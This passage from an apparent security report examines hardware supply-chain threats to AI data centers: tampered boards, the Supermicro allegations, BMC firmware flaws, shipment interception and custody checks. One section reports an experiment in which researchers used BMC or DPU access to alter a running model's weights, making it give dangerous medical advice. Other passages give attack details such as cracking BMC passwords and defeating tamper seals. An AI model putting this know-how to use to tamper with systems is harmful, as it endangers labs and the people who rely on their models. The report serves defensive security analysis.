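A larger problem is that much of what Mexico exports as servers arrived there as servers. Trays and finished racks share a tariff code, and S&P Global (2026) reported $28.4 billion of Mexican server imports from Taiwan. El Economista's *Cómputo y componentes aportan 8 de cada 10 dólares del alza exportadora* (2026) cites similar evidence from Mexico's central bank. Between January 2024 and September 2026, the dollar value of Mexico's manufactured exports other than vehicles nearly doubled, while factory output excluding transport equipment rose only 2.2 percent. UBS estimates that imports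 make up more than 95 percent of the inputs in Mexican-made computers and electronics.

Chinese parts disappear from the figures in the same way. If a Taiwanese plant mounts accelerators on a bare circuit board from China, the board enters Mexico as part of a Taiwanese tray and the United States as part of a Mexican rack. The 8 percent in the table counts only the parts that China shipped to the United States as parts. Even perfect figures would measure only value, and a part that costs a few dollars can matter a great deal to security. By Huang's figures, a GB300 rack costs $4 million and contains 1.5 million parts, so a suspect microcontroller would account for almost none of the price.

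### Parts from China and from single suppliers

China makes more than half of the world's printed circuit boards. Victory Giant, based in Huizhou in southern China, has become a major supplier for NVIDIA's systems. Chu and colleagues estimate that a Rubin rack uses about 2.3 times as much high-end circuit board, by area, as its predecessor. The board for the switch chips has 32 layers, and most of its wiring lies inside, where a camera cannot see it. X-rays can show the inner layers, but an inspector needs NVIDIA's drawings to know which wires belong there.

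A bare board contains no chips, so a manufacturer that wanted to tamper with one would have to bury a component in it or reroute a trace. Both are possible, but the change must pass electrical testing and must not disturb very fast signals. The tight tolerances for those signals probably protect the high-speed wiring fairly well, but they offer less protection to the slow lines that carry management commands.

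Power supplies are easier to alter because they contain their own small processors and firmware. Large makers such as Delta and Lite-On are Taiwanese and have factories in China and elsewhere. In NVIDIA's reference design, a Rubin rack has four power shelves with six supplies each, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 33,000 supplies. The rack can lose one shelf and keep running, but it would stop if a hidden command shut down all four. A compromised power supply is useful mainly for sabotage, because no model weights pass through it.

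The main worry with connectors is reliance on one company. Amphenol, an American company with factories in China and other countries, designed the connectors that join Rubin's boards. It was also the only supplier of the main network cable inside the previous generation's trays. A lab that distrusted one Amphenol factory could ask for parts from another, but could not easily change suppliers.

Aspeed, a Taiwanese chip designer, holds a similar position in management controllers. Its AST2600 chip is on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 network module, and most other server makers also use its products. Large cloud companies have more choice over this part than any other, because NVIDIA lets customers supply their own management, power and network modules if they fit the tray. A lab with enough engineers could have a trusted company build the management module and install it separately, so that the contract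 manufacturer never handled it.

### Who could tamper at each location

In China, the attacker may be the government. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and it applies to parts factories regardless of who owns them. Beijing also has influence over Taiwanese companies with large operations on the mainland. In October 2023, Chinese authorities opened tax and land-use investigations into Foxconn while its founder, Terry Gou, was running for president of Taiwan. Such pressure could make a company slower to refuse or report a government request, though nobody has shown that it has led to tampering.

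At Taiwan's server plants, as at its chip factories, the main danger is that China will recruit employees. Taiwan prosecuted 64 people for spying for China in 2024, according to its National Security Bureau, and many were current or former members of the armed forces. An engineer at a board plant would also be an obvious target, particularly one who regularly travels to the company's factories in China.

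Mexico's government is an unlikely attacker. The country's corruption and weak courts make a bribed employee the greater concern, and a lab could have trouble getting anyone prosecuted. Factories in Ciudad Juárez have long struggled with high staff turnover, which makes it easier for an attacker to get someone hired onto the assembly line. The server plants are highly automated and employ fewer people than car-parts factories do, so a company could afford to vet each worker more carefully.

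Plants in Texas are subject to American courts and easy to visit, but they are new, and so are their staff. NVIDIA said the Fort Worth plant had created over 500 jobs and would have 1,000 by the end of 2026. If so, by then about half of its workers will have been there for less than six months. As with chip factories, none of these locations gives much protection against an intruder in the company's network.

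Subcontracting makes it hard to know which of these places to worry about. A rack with a smaller company's name on it may contain trays from Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron, with boards from another plant. A large cloud company that orders directly can demand a list of sites and the right to inspect them, but a lab that rents computers from it has to rely on it to do so. In Plexal and GCSCC's workshop, 28 percent of organizations had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. But a Rubin buyer who distrusts all three makers of machine-assembled trays would have to accept hand-assembled trays or a different system.

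### Evidence from the plants

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a contract manufacturer, or a spy working at one, put a hardware implant in an AI server. The best-known allegation concerns server boards made by Supermicro's Chinese subcontractors, and the companies involved deny it. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because few buyers remove cold plates or X-ray boards, and those who found an implant might keep it secret.

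Criminals have, however, broken into the manufacturers' computer networks. Ransomware attackers hit a Foxconn plant in Ciudad Juárez in November 2020, and in April 2021 another group stole drawings of unreleased Apple laptops from Quanta. They wanted money, and there is no sign that they altered any products. A state could presumably break in the same way, and stolen drawings would help it design an alteration that fits the circuit board.

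### The rules on Chinese parts

Customs rules determine what duty an importer owes and do little to reveal tampering. Pegatron's representative described the rack in a letter, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection assumed in its ruling that the description was accurate and complete. The agency may check the facts later, but it would check where the trays came from, not whether someone had altered them.

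Federal buyers face stricter rules under the Trade Agreements Act, which requires many larger purchases to come from approved countries, including Taiwan and Mexico but not China. The Act also bases a product's origin on where it was last made into something new, so a server with Chinese circuit boards can qualify.

From December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. It does not require anyone to remove equipment already in use. It covers only chips, so it does not bar bare circuit boards or connectors from China.

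The section 5949 ban applies to federal agencies and, through their contracts, to the companies that supply them. A private lab can still buy servers with the banned chips for its own training cluster. If the lab sells AI services to the government, the ban may cover the equipment that runs them, depending on how officials apply it. An older law against Huawei and ZTE equipment is broader in one respect, because it also restricts what federal contractors use in their own operations. Private buyers may benefit from section 5949 too, since a manufacturer that sells the same rack to everyone has a reason to remove the banned chips from every rack.

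Compliance will rest largely on paperwork, because the law lets contractors rely on their suppliers' certificates without commissioning independent audits. A lab could demand the same certificates in its own contracts, but would find them hard to check even with the rack open, because SMIC makes chips for other companies and a chip usually carries its designer's name.

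## Server boards: the Supermicro allegations and the management controller

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, a server company in San Jose, California. The companies involved denied it, and nobody has shown the public one of the chips. The baseboard management controller (BMC) gives attackers an easier way into a server than an added chip, because it is already on the board and can control the whole machine. Attackers have exploited flaws in its firmware.

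### What Bloomberg reported

*The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018) reported that Amazon planned to buy Elemental Technologies, a video company whose servers Supermicro assembled, and had an outside firm check those servers in 2015. The testers reportedly found a chip about the size of a grain of rice that was not part of the board's design. Chinese military agents had supposedly bribed or threatened managers at Supermicro's subcontractors in China to add it. According to *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018), the reported targets included Apple and US military and intelligence agencies.

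The chip was allegedly made to look like a signal conditioning coupler, an ordinary small component. According to the article, it was connected to the BMC and could alter the server's instructions so that the server would accept more code from the attackers' computers. The reporters cited 17 unnamed people and said the attack had reached almost 30 companies.

### The denials and the audit

Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any of its servers and was not under a gag order. It repeated the denial in a letter to Congress. Amazon's denial was just as specific, and both companies joined Supermicro in calling for a retraction, which Bloomberg refused. These denials deserve more weight than an ordinary "no comment" because a listed company that lies to Congress and its shareholders takes a serious legal risk.

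Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies, which is weaker than saying they had investigated and found nothing. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, went further, saying he had no lead to follow despite his wide access to intelligence. He asked anyone with first-hand knowledge to come forward.

Supermicro hired the investigations firm Nardello & Co., which tested samples of boards then in production and of older models sold to Apple and Amazon, and checked design files and software. Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)* records that the audit found no malicious chips. Supermicro moved its manufacturing out of China anyway. The result is evidence against a large operation, but much weaker evidence against an attack on a few hundred boards for chosen customers, because a sample could easily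 miss them and the company under suspicion was paying for the audit.

### The 2021 follow-up

Robertson and Riley's *The Long Hack* (2021) described a much longer series of events. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon found servers sending information about its networks to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine. The FBI opened a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers under secret warrants, according to five officials. The article also reported that in 2014 Intel traced a break-in to malware from Supermicro's own update site.

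The second article had some named sources. Jay Tabb, a former senior FBI official, spoke in general terms about Chinese interference with Supermicro's products. An adviser to two security firms said the FBI had asked the firms in 2018 to help analyze Supermicro equipment with added chips. Supermicro called the allegations inaccurate and said the government had never contacted it about such an investigation.

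The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the attack described in the first article was plausible but did not believe it had happened. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in bulk, a photograph would have appeared by then, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. After the follow-up, he conceded in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) that he seemed to have been wrong. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, was less convinced by the follow-up.

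Schneier's first argument still looks good. The follow-up added witnesses, some of whom were repeating what others had told them, but it produced no board. It made a convincing case that American investigators had suspected Supermicro's supply chain for years. The incidents at the Pentagon and Intel also concerned altered firmware and updates, which are much easier to tamper with than a board's design.

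### What would have settled it

Bloomberg illustrated the chip with drawings and photographs of a stand-in. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware specialist quoted in the 2018 article, later said he had explained to the reporters how such an implant could work in theory and had sent them a picture from a parts catalog when they asked what a coupler looked like. He said he was uneasy when the finished story matched his explanation so closely.

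One affected board could have settled much of the dispute. Independent laboratories could have compared it with Supermicro's design files, removed the extra part and photographed the circuit inside. They would also have needed the board's serial number and a record of who had held it, because someone could have soldered the chip on after the board left the factory. Test reports from 2015 or recordings of the server contacting the attackers' computers would also have helped. If the article was right, several companies and the FBI had such evidence, and nobody has leaked any of it in more than eight years.

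The claim that Apple and Amazon found spy chips remains unproved, and the companies' specific denials make it doubtful. A secret operation against fewer boards is harder to rule out, because the victims and investigators would have had reasons to keep quiet.

### Added parts that worked

Public demonstrations soon showed that such an implant was technically possible. At a hacker conference in Germany in December 2018, the researcher Trammell Hudson presented an attack on a Supermicro board. He inserted a circuit into the line between the BMC and the memory chip that holds its firmware, where the board has a small resistor. The circuit changed some bits as the controller read them, which let him run his own commands. His test circuit was far larger than a resistor, but he argued that a purpose-built chip could fit in the same space.

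In 2019, Monta Elkins soldered a chip about 5 millimeters across inside a Cisco firewall, a device that filters network traffic. When the firewall started, the chip posed as an administrator at a terminal and created a new account with full control. Elkins spent less than $200, mostly on tools.

Counterfeiters had already used a similar trick on products they sold. In 2020, the security company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco network switches and found added circuitry that bypassed the check for genuine software. It found no backdoor, so the circuitry was probably meant only to make the copies work. But the switches had passed through the supply chain to a customer, who became suspicious only when a software update stopped them from working.

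These cases establish that a small added part can take over a device, and they show nothing about what happened at Supermicro's subcontractors.

### Photographing and X-raying boards

Board factories already photograph their products to catch missing or crooked parts. A buyer can photograph each board on delivery and compare the picture with one of a trusted board. This should reveal a chip where the design has none, and it doesn't require the powerful microscopes needed to inspect the circuits inside a chip.

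Visual comparison fails when a malicious part looks like the one it replaces, such as a resistor with a circuit inside that has the same size, color and markings as an ordinary one. Manufacturers also substitute equivalent components when one runs short, so two untampered boards of the same model may look different. Investigating every difference would waste a lot of time, but an inspector who learns to ignore small ones may miss an implant.

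X-rays can show solder joints beneath a chip and, with a three-dimensional scan, the copper inside the board. They can also reveal a resistor that contains a chip, because its internal metal has the wrong shape for a resistor. But silicon absorbs few X-rays, so a thin chip buried between the board's layers shows up mainly through its metal connections, which are easy to overlook among thousands of similar ones. X-rays also don't show what firmware a memory chip holds.

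An inspector can also send a short electrical pulse along a trace and measure the reflections. An added part changes the reflections, even if it looks like it belongs on the board. Normal differences between boards also change them somewhat, so this test works best on a few important traces, such as the one Hudson attacked.

Inspecting every board in a cluster is much more practical than imaging every chip. The 50,000 boards in a Rubin cluster of 100,000 accelerators would take one machine

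50,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 8,300 hours

at ten minutes each, or a little under a year. Ten machines could do it in five weeks, and the boards would still work afterward. Detailed three-dimensional scans could take several times longer. The bigger obstacle is the cold plate, which also blocks much of the X-ray beam. The buyer would have to inspect the boards before the plant attached the plates, and so would need its own people and machines inside the contract manufacturer's factory.

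To catch a part added to every board, the buyer would also need the vendor's drawings and parts list as a golden reference.

### A second computer on the board

An attacker who controls the BMC doesn't need to add anything to the board. TechSpot describes the BMC as a separate computer with its own operating system and network address, which administrators use to restart a server or reinstall its software. HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero, calls such systems "the official backdoors for important systems." According to his *Lights Out* slides for the DEF CON conference, the BMC can also act as the server's keyboard and screen, present a false disk for the server to start from, and replace the server's own firmware.

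A careful operator puts the management controllers (BMCs) on a separate network. *Lights Out* (2026), Moore's Black Hat slides, shows how this can fail. On many boards the BMC can share the server's network cable, which puts it behind filtering rules written only for the server. On several brands, an administrator can switch the BMC to the shared cable with a single command. The server and its BMC are also connected inside the case by links that bypass the network switch. Through some of these links, software on the server can add a BMC account or install new firmware without a password, so an intruder in either the server or the BMC may be able to reach the other.

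Passwords give limited protection against people in the supply chain. A worker who handles the server can often read its initial password from a label. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* reports that more devices than ever keep that factory password, and that many of these passwords use a narrow set of characters. IPMI, a common management protocol, also reveals a scrambled form of the password before login, which lets an attacker test guesses offline. There are about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) possible passwords of ten capital letters, and a computer testing ten billion a second could try them all in four hours.

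Management controller firmware comes from few sources. Large brands such as Dell and HPE write their own for many servers, but others adapt MegaRAC, a product from American Megatrends (AMI), or the open-source OpenBMC. After researchers found three flaws in MegaRAC, Version 2's *Finding MegaRAC BMC assets on your network* (2022) listed 15 companies whose products could contain it, including NVIDIA, Lenovo and Quanta. A state that inserted a flaw into AMI's code, or found one there, could exploit it in servers from many brands, and a lab that bought from two server makers for safety might get the same firmware from both.

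### Serious flaws since 2024

| Disclosed | Firmware | What an attacker could do | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Supermicro | Run code on the BMC without logging in | None reported at disclosure |
| March 2025 | AMI MegaRAC | Take control of the BMC without a password | Yes, confirmed in June 2025 |
| September 2025 | Supermicro, two flaws | Install altered firmware that passes the signature check | None reported at disclosure |
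| August–September 2026 | OpenBMC, AMI, Supermicro, Dell, HPE and others | Varies; includes bypassing the login | None reported at disclosure |

The AMI flaw was the first BMC vulnerability that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of those known to be exploited. An attacker could create an administrator account by sending the controller a web request with a forged header. The article *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* named NVIDIA and Supermicro among the makers using the affected product line. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, thought Chinese espionage groups were the most likely attackers, but this was a guess because no details of the attacks were public.

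The two Supermicro flaws matter more for the supply chain. A BMC should accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. The security company Binarly found that an attacker could make the signature check examine an untouched copy of the original code while the BMC ran different code. The attack requires administrator access, which a factory worker or an agency holding the server in transit could easily have. Binarly's Alex Matrosov told Ars Technica that the flaws affected AI data centers, and one of them got around an earlier fix (*Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*).

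Altered BMC firmware survives when the operator wipes the server's disks or reinstalls its operating system. Attackers relied on this in ILObleed, malicious firmware reported in 2021 that repeatedly erased the disks of HPE servers. HPE had fixed the underlying flaw four years earlier, but the victims hadn't installed the update.

Slow updating is still common. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported on Moore's August 2026 scans, which found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, 54 percent of them with at least one of his newly discovered flaws. Of more than 120,000 BMCs inside company networks, 29 percent had a critical flaw. A well-run AI lab should do better than these companies, but a state that tampers with a server before delivery doesn't need an exposed controller or a late update. runZero listed OpenBMC among the affected products,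 and a runZero researcher writing as todb (2026) disclosed its login flaws in September, in *Lights Out*. These flaws had evidently gone unnoticed even though anyone can read OpenBMC's code.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-center BMC firmware and built nine working attacks.

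A lab could check for altered firmware by reading the memory chip directly with a separate tool and comparing the contents with the vendor's release. Querying the BMC for its firmware version is less useful, since altered firmware can report a false one. A 100,000-accelerator Rubin cluster has 25,000 compute trays. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 2,100 hours, roughly a year's work for one technician. The check would catch altered firmware that exploited Binarly's flaws. It would miss both a backdoor in the vendor's own release and Hudson's implant, which leaves the memory chip unchanged and alters the data on its way to the controller.

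### Changing a model's answers from below

On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published an experiment that used this kind of access on an AI model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says NVIDIA partnered with the company on the work, which used an NVIDIA computing platform. The aim was to show that an attacker could change a model's behavior without altering the stored files that a lab normally checks.

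A lab can verify a model's files before loading them, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint with a saved one. But the server then copies the weights into memory, where a sufficiently privileged component can change them without altering the files, which would still pass a second check. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium describing this as "an integrity gap between the trusted artifact that was loaded" and what is running.

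*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026), describes an attack in which researchers remotely altered the weights of a running model. In one test, this raised the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

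That minute excludes the time needed to break in. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's coverage, explains that the attacker first needs access to the BMC or to the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change the server's memory. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them.

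NVIDIA's reply is fair if those protections are on and stay on. But a BMC can usually change a server's startup settings, so an attacker who controls it might be able to switch some of the protections off at the next restart. Someone who tampered with the server before delivery could also leave them off from the start. A lab therefore needs a way to confirm the settings without relying on the BMC, which is part of the purpose of attestation.

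Making a specific change to a model is harder than corrupting it at random, because the attacker has to know which weights to alter. They can work this out on their own machines if the model is published, but they would probably have to steal a copy first if a lab has kept it secret. The access that Eclypsium assumed could also help them steal it, since a DPU that can change memory can also read it, and DPUs normally send data over the network. For a lab worried mainly about theft, this ability to read memory may be the more serious problem.

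In a passage quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), Eclypsium also warned of changes subtler than bad medical advice, such as a model favoring an unsafe software component or writing a particular insecure pattern into code. An operator could look for such changes by sending the same questions to several servers and comparing the answers. But this would reveal a narrow change only if one of the questions touched on it, and it would fail if the attacker had altered every server.

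Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN, which had the story exclusively, and considered them credible (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Eclypsium sells products that monitor firmware and AI infrastructure, so it profits when buyers worry about these layers. It also joined NVIDIA's program for startups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025), and NVIDIA announced its own new security platform around the time the experiment came out. Both companies therefore had a reason to publicize an attack that their products are meant to stop, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

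## Interception in transit and custody from factory to data center

Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents bugged 16 IBM typewriters belonging to American diplomats in Moscow and Leningrad. They probably fitted the bugs while Soviet customs officers held the machines on their way to the embassy and the consulate. The NSA found the bugs in 1984 during Project GUNMAN. The United States has revealed more about this case than most other victims of interdiction have about theirs. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes the search and the precautions that agency staff took when they shipped replacements.

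### Project GUNMAN

The typewriters were Selectrics, which print with a rotating ball covered in letters. Small metal arms turn and tilt the ball, and their movements depend on the character being typed. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with magnetic ones, and a metal support bar with one that looked solid but had sensors and a radio transmitter inside. The sensors detected the arms' movements, and after every eight characters the bug sent the data to a nearby listening post in a short burst. Encrypting the diplomats' messages afterward didn't protect them, because the Soviets already had the text. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour.

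American inspectors missed the bugs for about eight years. Much of their radio equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect the bugs' short bursts. The Soviets also hid the bursts among television signals and could switch the bugs off during an inspection. In 1978 a technician X-rayed some of the typewriters but assumed that any bug would be in the power system, and checked only the motor, switch and starting capacitor. The bugs in use at the time ran on batteries, so the X-rays showed nothing unusual.

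The Americans finally looked harder because the NSA learned in 1983 that an allied government had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy's equipment. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan to replace the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and bring the old machines to the United States. About 25 people X-rayed them and compared the pictures with known standards for each model. They examined the encryption machines first, because many of them expected to find the bug there. On July 23 a technician who had moved on to the typewriters noticed an extra coil on a power switch and X-rayed the whole machine.

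The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether it was a bug. Some Selectrics had a memory, which could explain extra circuits, but nobody could explain why so many were inside a metal bar. Six of the 44 typewriters in the first shipment were bugged, and later searches found ten more. NSA staff also discovered that the embassy's equipment often did not match its original diagrams, a problem that inspectors of server boards face too.

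Poor records made it hard to assess the damage. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not find out who had used the bugged typewriters. A lab that finds an implant will want to know which other machines came in the same shipment and what they have processed since. It should therefore keep delivery records for at least as long as it keeps the machines.

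### Shipping ten tons to Moscow

The new equipment had to pass through the Soviet Union, which had bugged the equipment it was replacing. Before it left, NSA staff tested, X-rayed and took apart every item, and recorded any oddities so that they could recognize new ones if the item came back for inspection. They coated components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy. The crates traveled as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs officers were not supposed to inspect. The staples in the burlap wrapping had microscopic markings, and light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door.

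When the loading crane at the air base in Delaware was out of order, the NSA rented another so the equipment would not have to wait there. Two couriers with security clearances flew with the equipment to Germany, where American guards watched it in a warehouse until aircraft could take it to Moscow in stages. At the embassy, NSA staff stored it overnight in the attic, with alarms wired to the Marine guards. The agency found no sign that the Soviets had interfered with it.

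The embassy needed 250 replacement typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50 and gave them to the most sensitive offices. A lab that rejected a large batch of accelerators might also have to keep using machines it didn't fully trust.

The shipment weighed about ten tons. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 1,390 Vera Rubin racks, which at two tonnes each would weigh roughly 300 times as much. A lab could still copy the use of couriers, sensors and a guarded warehouse, because one guard can watch many racks. Taking apart and X-raying everything before shipping would be much harder, since NSA staff needed two months of intense work to do that for ten tons.

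### Routers opened on the way

The NSA has also intercepted equipment on its way to other buyers. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from its internal newsletter that became public in 2014, describes the procedure. Staff divert a shipment of servers or routers to a secret location, install "beacon implants," repack the devices and send them on to the buyer. In one case a beacon connected back to the agency several months later, and the agency used it to survey the buyer's network. The article ranks these interceptions among the most productive operations of the NSA's hacking unit because they place access points inside networks that are hard to enter.

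Photographs released with the article showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* notes that the document gave no information about specific Cisco products. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and Cisco later began shipping some equipment to decoy addresses, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015).

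Decoy addresses make sense because an interceptor chooses crates by their destination. According to a fuller version of the NSA article, which Der Spiegel published in January 2015, the agency knew its implanted devices were going to Syria's state telecommunications company. If the label had named an unrelated office, the agency would have needed another way to identify the box.

An AI lab could use this method for spare parts and network cards, which are small enough to deliver anywhere. It would help much less with racks, because few buildings can power and cool hundreds of them, and a state can find out which of those buildings a lab uses. But racks are harder to intercept than routers, because someone has to divert a truck and unload two tonnes of equipment without causing a suspicious delay. An agency might prefer to intercept the trays on their way to the rack plant, while they are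 still in separate boxes, although it might not yet know which customer will receive them.

### A supplier run by the attacker

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn. Hezbollah had bought the devices, with the explosives already inside, from companies that Israeli intelligence controlled.

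In *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024), two retired Israeli agents say they used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to partner with the Taiwanese pager brand Gold Apollo, which did not know who they were. By September, Hezbollah's members were carrying 5,000 of the pagers. The walkie-talkie operation had started ten years earlier.

The pager and its battery were new products with no track record, so the agents invented one. Online shops listed the battery, and a forum user praised its performance. The seller kept lowering the price until Hezbollah's buyer accepted.

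Hezbollah inspected the pagers with airport security scanners, which raised no alarm because neither the explosive nor the detonator contained metal. It later noticed that the batteries were running down too quickly, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the battery pack, which therefore stored much less energy than a normal pack of that weight. A simple capacity test would have shown that something was wrong with the pack, but not what the problem was.

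Shipping controls would not have helped, because the pagers arrived exactly as their manufacturer had built them. A signed parts list would not have helped either, because it would have been accurate. A lab that orders accelerators directly from NVIDIA has little reason to fear this kind of fraud, but it also buys cables, optical transceivers and power supplies, sometimes from companies it hardly knows. It can at least check that those companies exist. Reuters found that one website promoting the pager gave the address of a Hong Kong company that did not appear in the city's corporate records.

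### Custody for one AI rack

If a lab orders a Vera Rubin rack that a Mexican plant will assemble from Taiwanese trays, the chain of custody should begin with the tray maker in Taiwan. The tray maker should record the model, serial number and firmware version of each board, processor, memory module and network card. The record should also include photographs and X-rays of the boards, which have to be taken before the cold plates are attached.

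The manufacturer then turns the parts list into a platform certificate, a digitally signed record for one machine. In most designs, the certificate also identifies the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own private key. On arrival, the buyer's software checks the manufacturer's signature, confirms that the machine has the right TPM, and compares the parts the machine reports with those in the certificate. A valid certificate copied to another machine fails the TPM check because that machine has a different TPM.

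*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a NIST demonstration of such certificates with several manufacturers. Dell's service, Secured Component Verification, keeps the server's private key in the BMC. HPE's tool can check a server that has no network connection, while Intel's buyers download the records from a web portal. If each of the 27 trays in a Rubin rack had its own certificate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 37,500. Software can easily compare that many, but the tray makers would have to agree to issue them.

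The plant that builds the tray should create the certificate. If the rack plant in Mexico creates it instead, the certificate will list whatever arrived from Taiwan, including any part swapped on the way.

Before the rack leaves, staff put numbered seals on the trays, the rack and the crate, photograph them, and send the numbers and pictures to the lab separately. The lab chooses a carrier whose employees it has vetted, sets the route and pays for two drivers so nobody is alone with the load. A tracker reports the truck's position, and sensors record light or movement inside the crate. An unexplained hour-long stop gives the lab a reason to inspect that rack more closely than the others.

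At the data center, staff check the seals and the travel log before unpacking. They connect the rack to a quarantine network, which has no access to the lab's weights or its other machines. They boot each tray from the lab's own copy of an operating system, run the certificate check and compare the firmware with the vendor's release. Only trays that pass go into the inventory and join the cluster.

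### What a parts list can catch

Suppose the certificate lists a network card with serial number A100, and someone replaces it in transit with card B200. The server reports B200, which doesn't match the certificate, so the check fails.

A better-prepared attacker programs the new card to identify itself as an A100, and the check passes. The lab can prevent this if the part has its own secret key. The Seagate hard drives in NIST's demonstration had such keys. The software sent each drive a challenge, and the drive signed its reply. Serial numbers are easy to copy, but a counterfeit drive can't produce the signature without the key.

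The attacker could also leave the card alone and add a small device to the server's memory connection, as researchers did in TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on encrypted memory. A passive device like this does not identify itself to the server, so it is missing from the list the server reports. It is also missing from the certificate, because the factory never installed it, so the two lists still match.

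| Change made in transit | Result of comparing the lists |
|---|---|
| Card replaced by one with a different serial number | Mismatch |
| Card replaced by one that copies the old serial number | Match, unless the card must also sign a challenge |
| Memory module removed | Mismatch |
| Passive device added to the memory connection | Match |
| Metal part replaced by one with a bug inside, as in the typewriters | Match |

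To find the last two changes, someone has to look inside the machine and compare it with the factory's photographs and X-rays. Checking the machine's parts against the factory's list also depends on the firmware that reports them. An attacker who has altered that firmware could make it repeat the list, which is a particular worry when the BMC is involved in the check.

NIST tested fairly simple cases. Diamond and colleagues gave Intel's tool the parts record of a different machine and then an incorrect certificate, and it rejected both. They imitated a part swap by changing the hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the monitoring system detected the change. They also opened the case of an HP laptop, which locked itself. They describe no attempt to disguise a substitute part, and they say their work was not a "red-team exercise," in which testers play the attacker.

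The demonstration used laptops, ordinary servers and hard drives. Intel's tool scanned parts including processors, memory and power supplies, but no accelerators. NIST also warned that some of the software was experimental. The tests are good evidence that the method catches careless substitutions and deliveries of the wrong machine, which probably covers most counterfeiting. They provide little evidence of whether it would catch a state that has obtained a certificate for the same model and studied how the check works.

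### Repairs and returned parts

A legitimate repair causes the same mismatch as a malicious swap, so someone has to update the record afterward. In NIST's demonstration, the machine's owner could issue a delta certificate, a signed list of changes that refers to the original certificate. Dell's technicians instead use special tools to create a new list, which the company signs. Anyone who can approve such changes can also approve a tampered part. A lab could reduce this risk by having one person install the part and another check its delivery history before signing.

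Repairs are frequent in a large cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100s, faulty accelerators and accelerator memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have

220 / 54 × 100,000 / 16,384 ≈ 25

such faults a day. Not every fault requires a new part, but the technicians will be busy, and busy people approve things without looking closely.

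A lab can make interception harder by buying most of its spares along with the cluster. It can put them through the same checks, keep them under guard and pick one at random when something fails. An agency that learns of a breakdown will then have no delivery to intercept. Boards returned from outside repair are riskier, because the repairer had a good excuse for replacing components. The lab should treat them as new purchases, or buy replacements instead of taking them back.

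### How well seals work

A seal is meant to leave evidence that a crate was opened, not to prevent the opening, so an attacker has to repair the seal or replace it with a copy that will pass inspection. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had spent 13 years studying how to do this and had assessed hundreds of seals and cargo security programs.

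The team defeated every type of seal it examined. The times ranged from three seconds to two hours and averaged four minutes, according to an announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the study to another 198 seals. For the 244 seals the team eventually defeated, the fastest attack on each took 1.4 minutes on average, and half took 43 seconds or less. The tools and supplies typically cost about $5.

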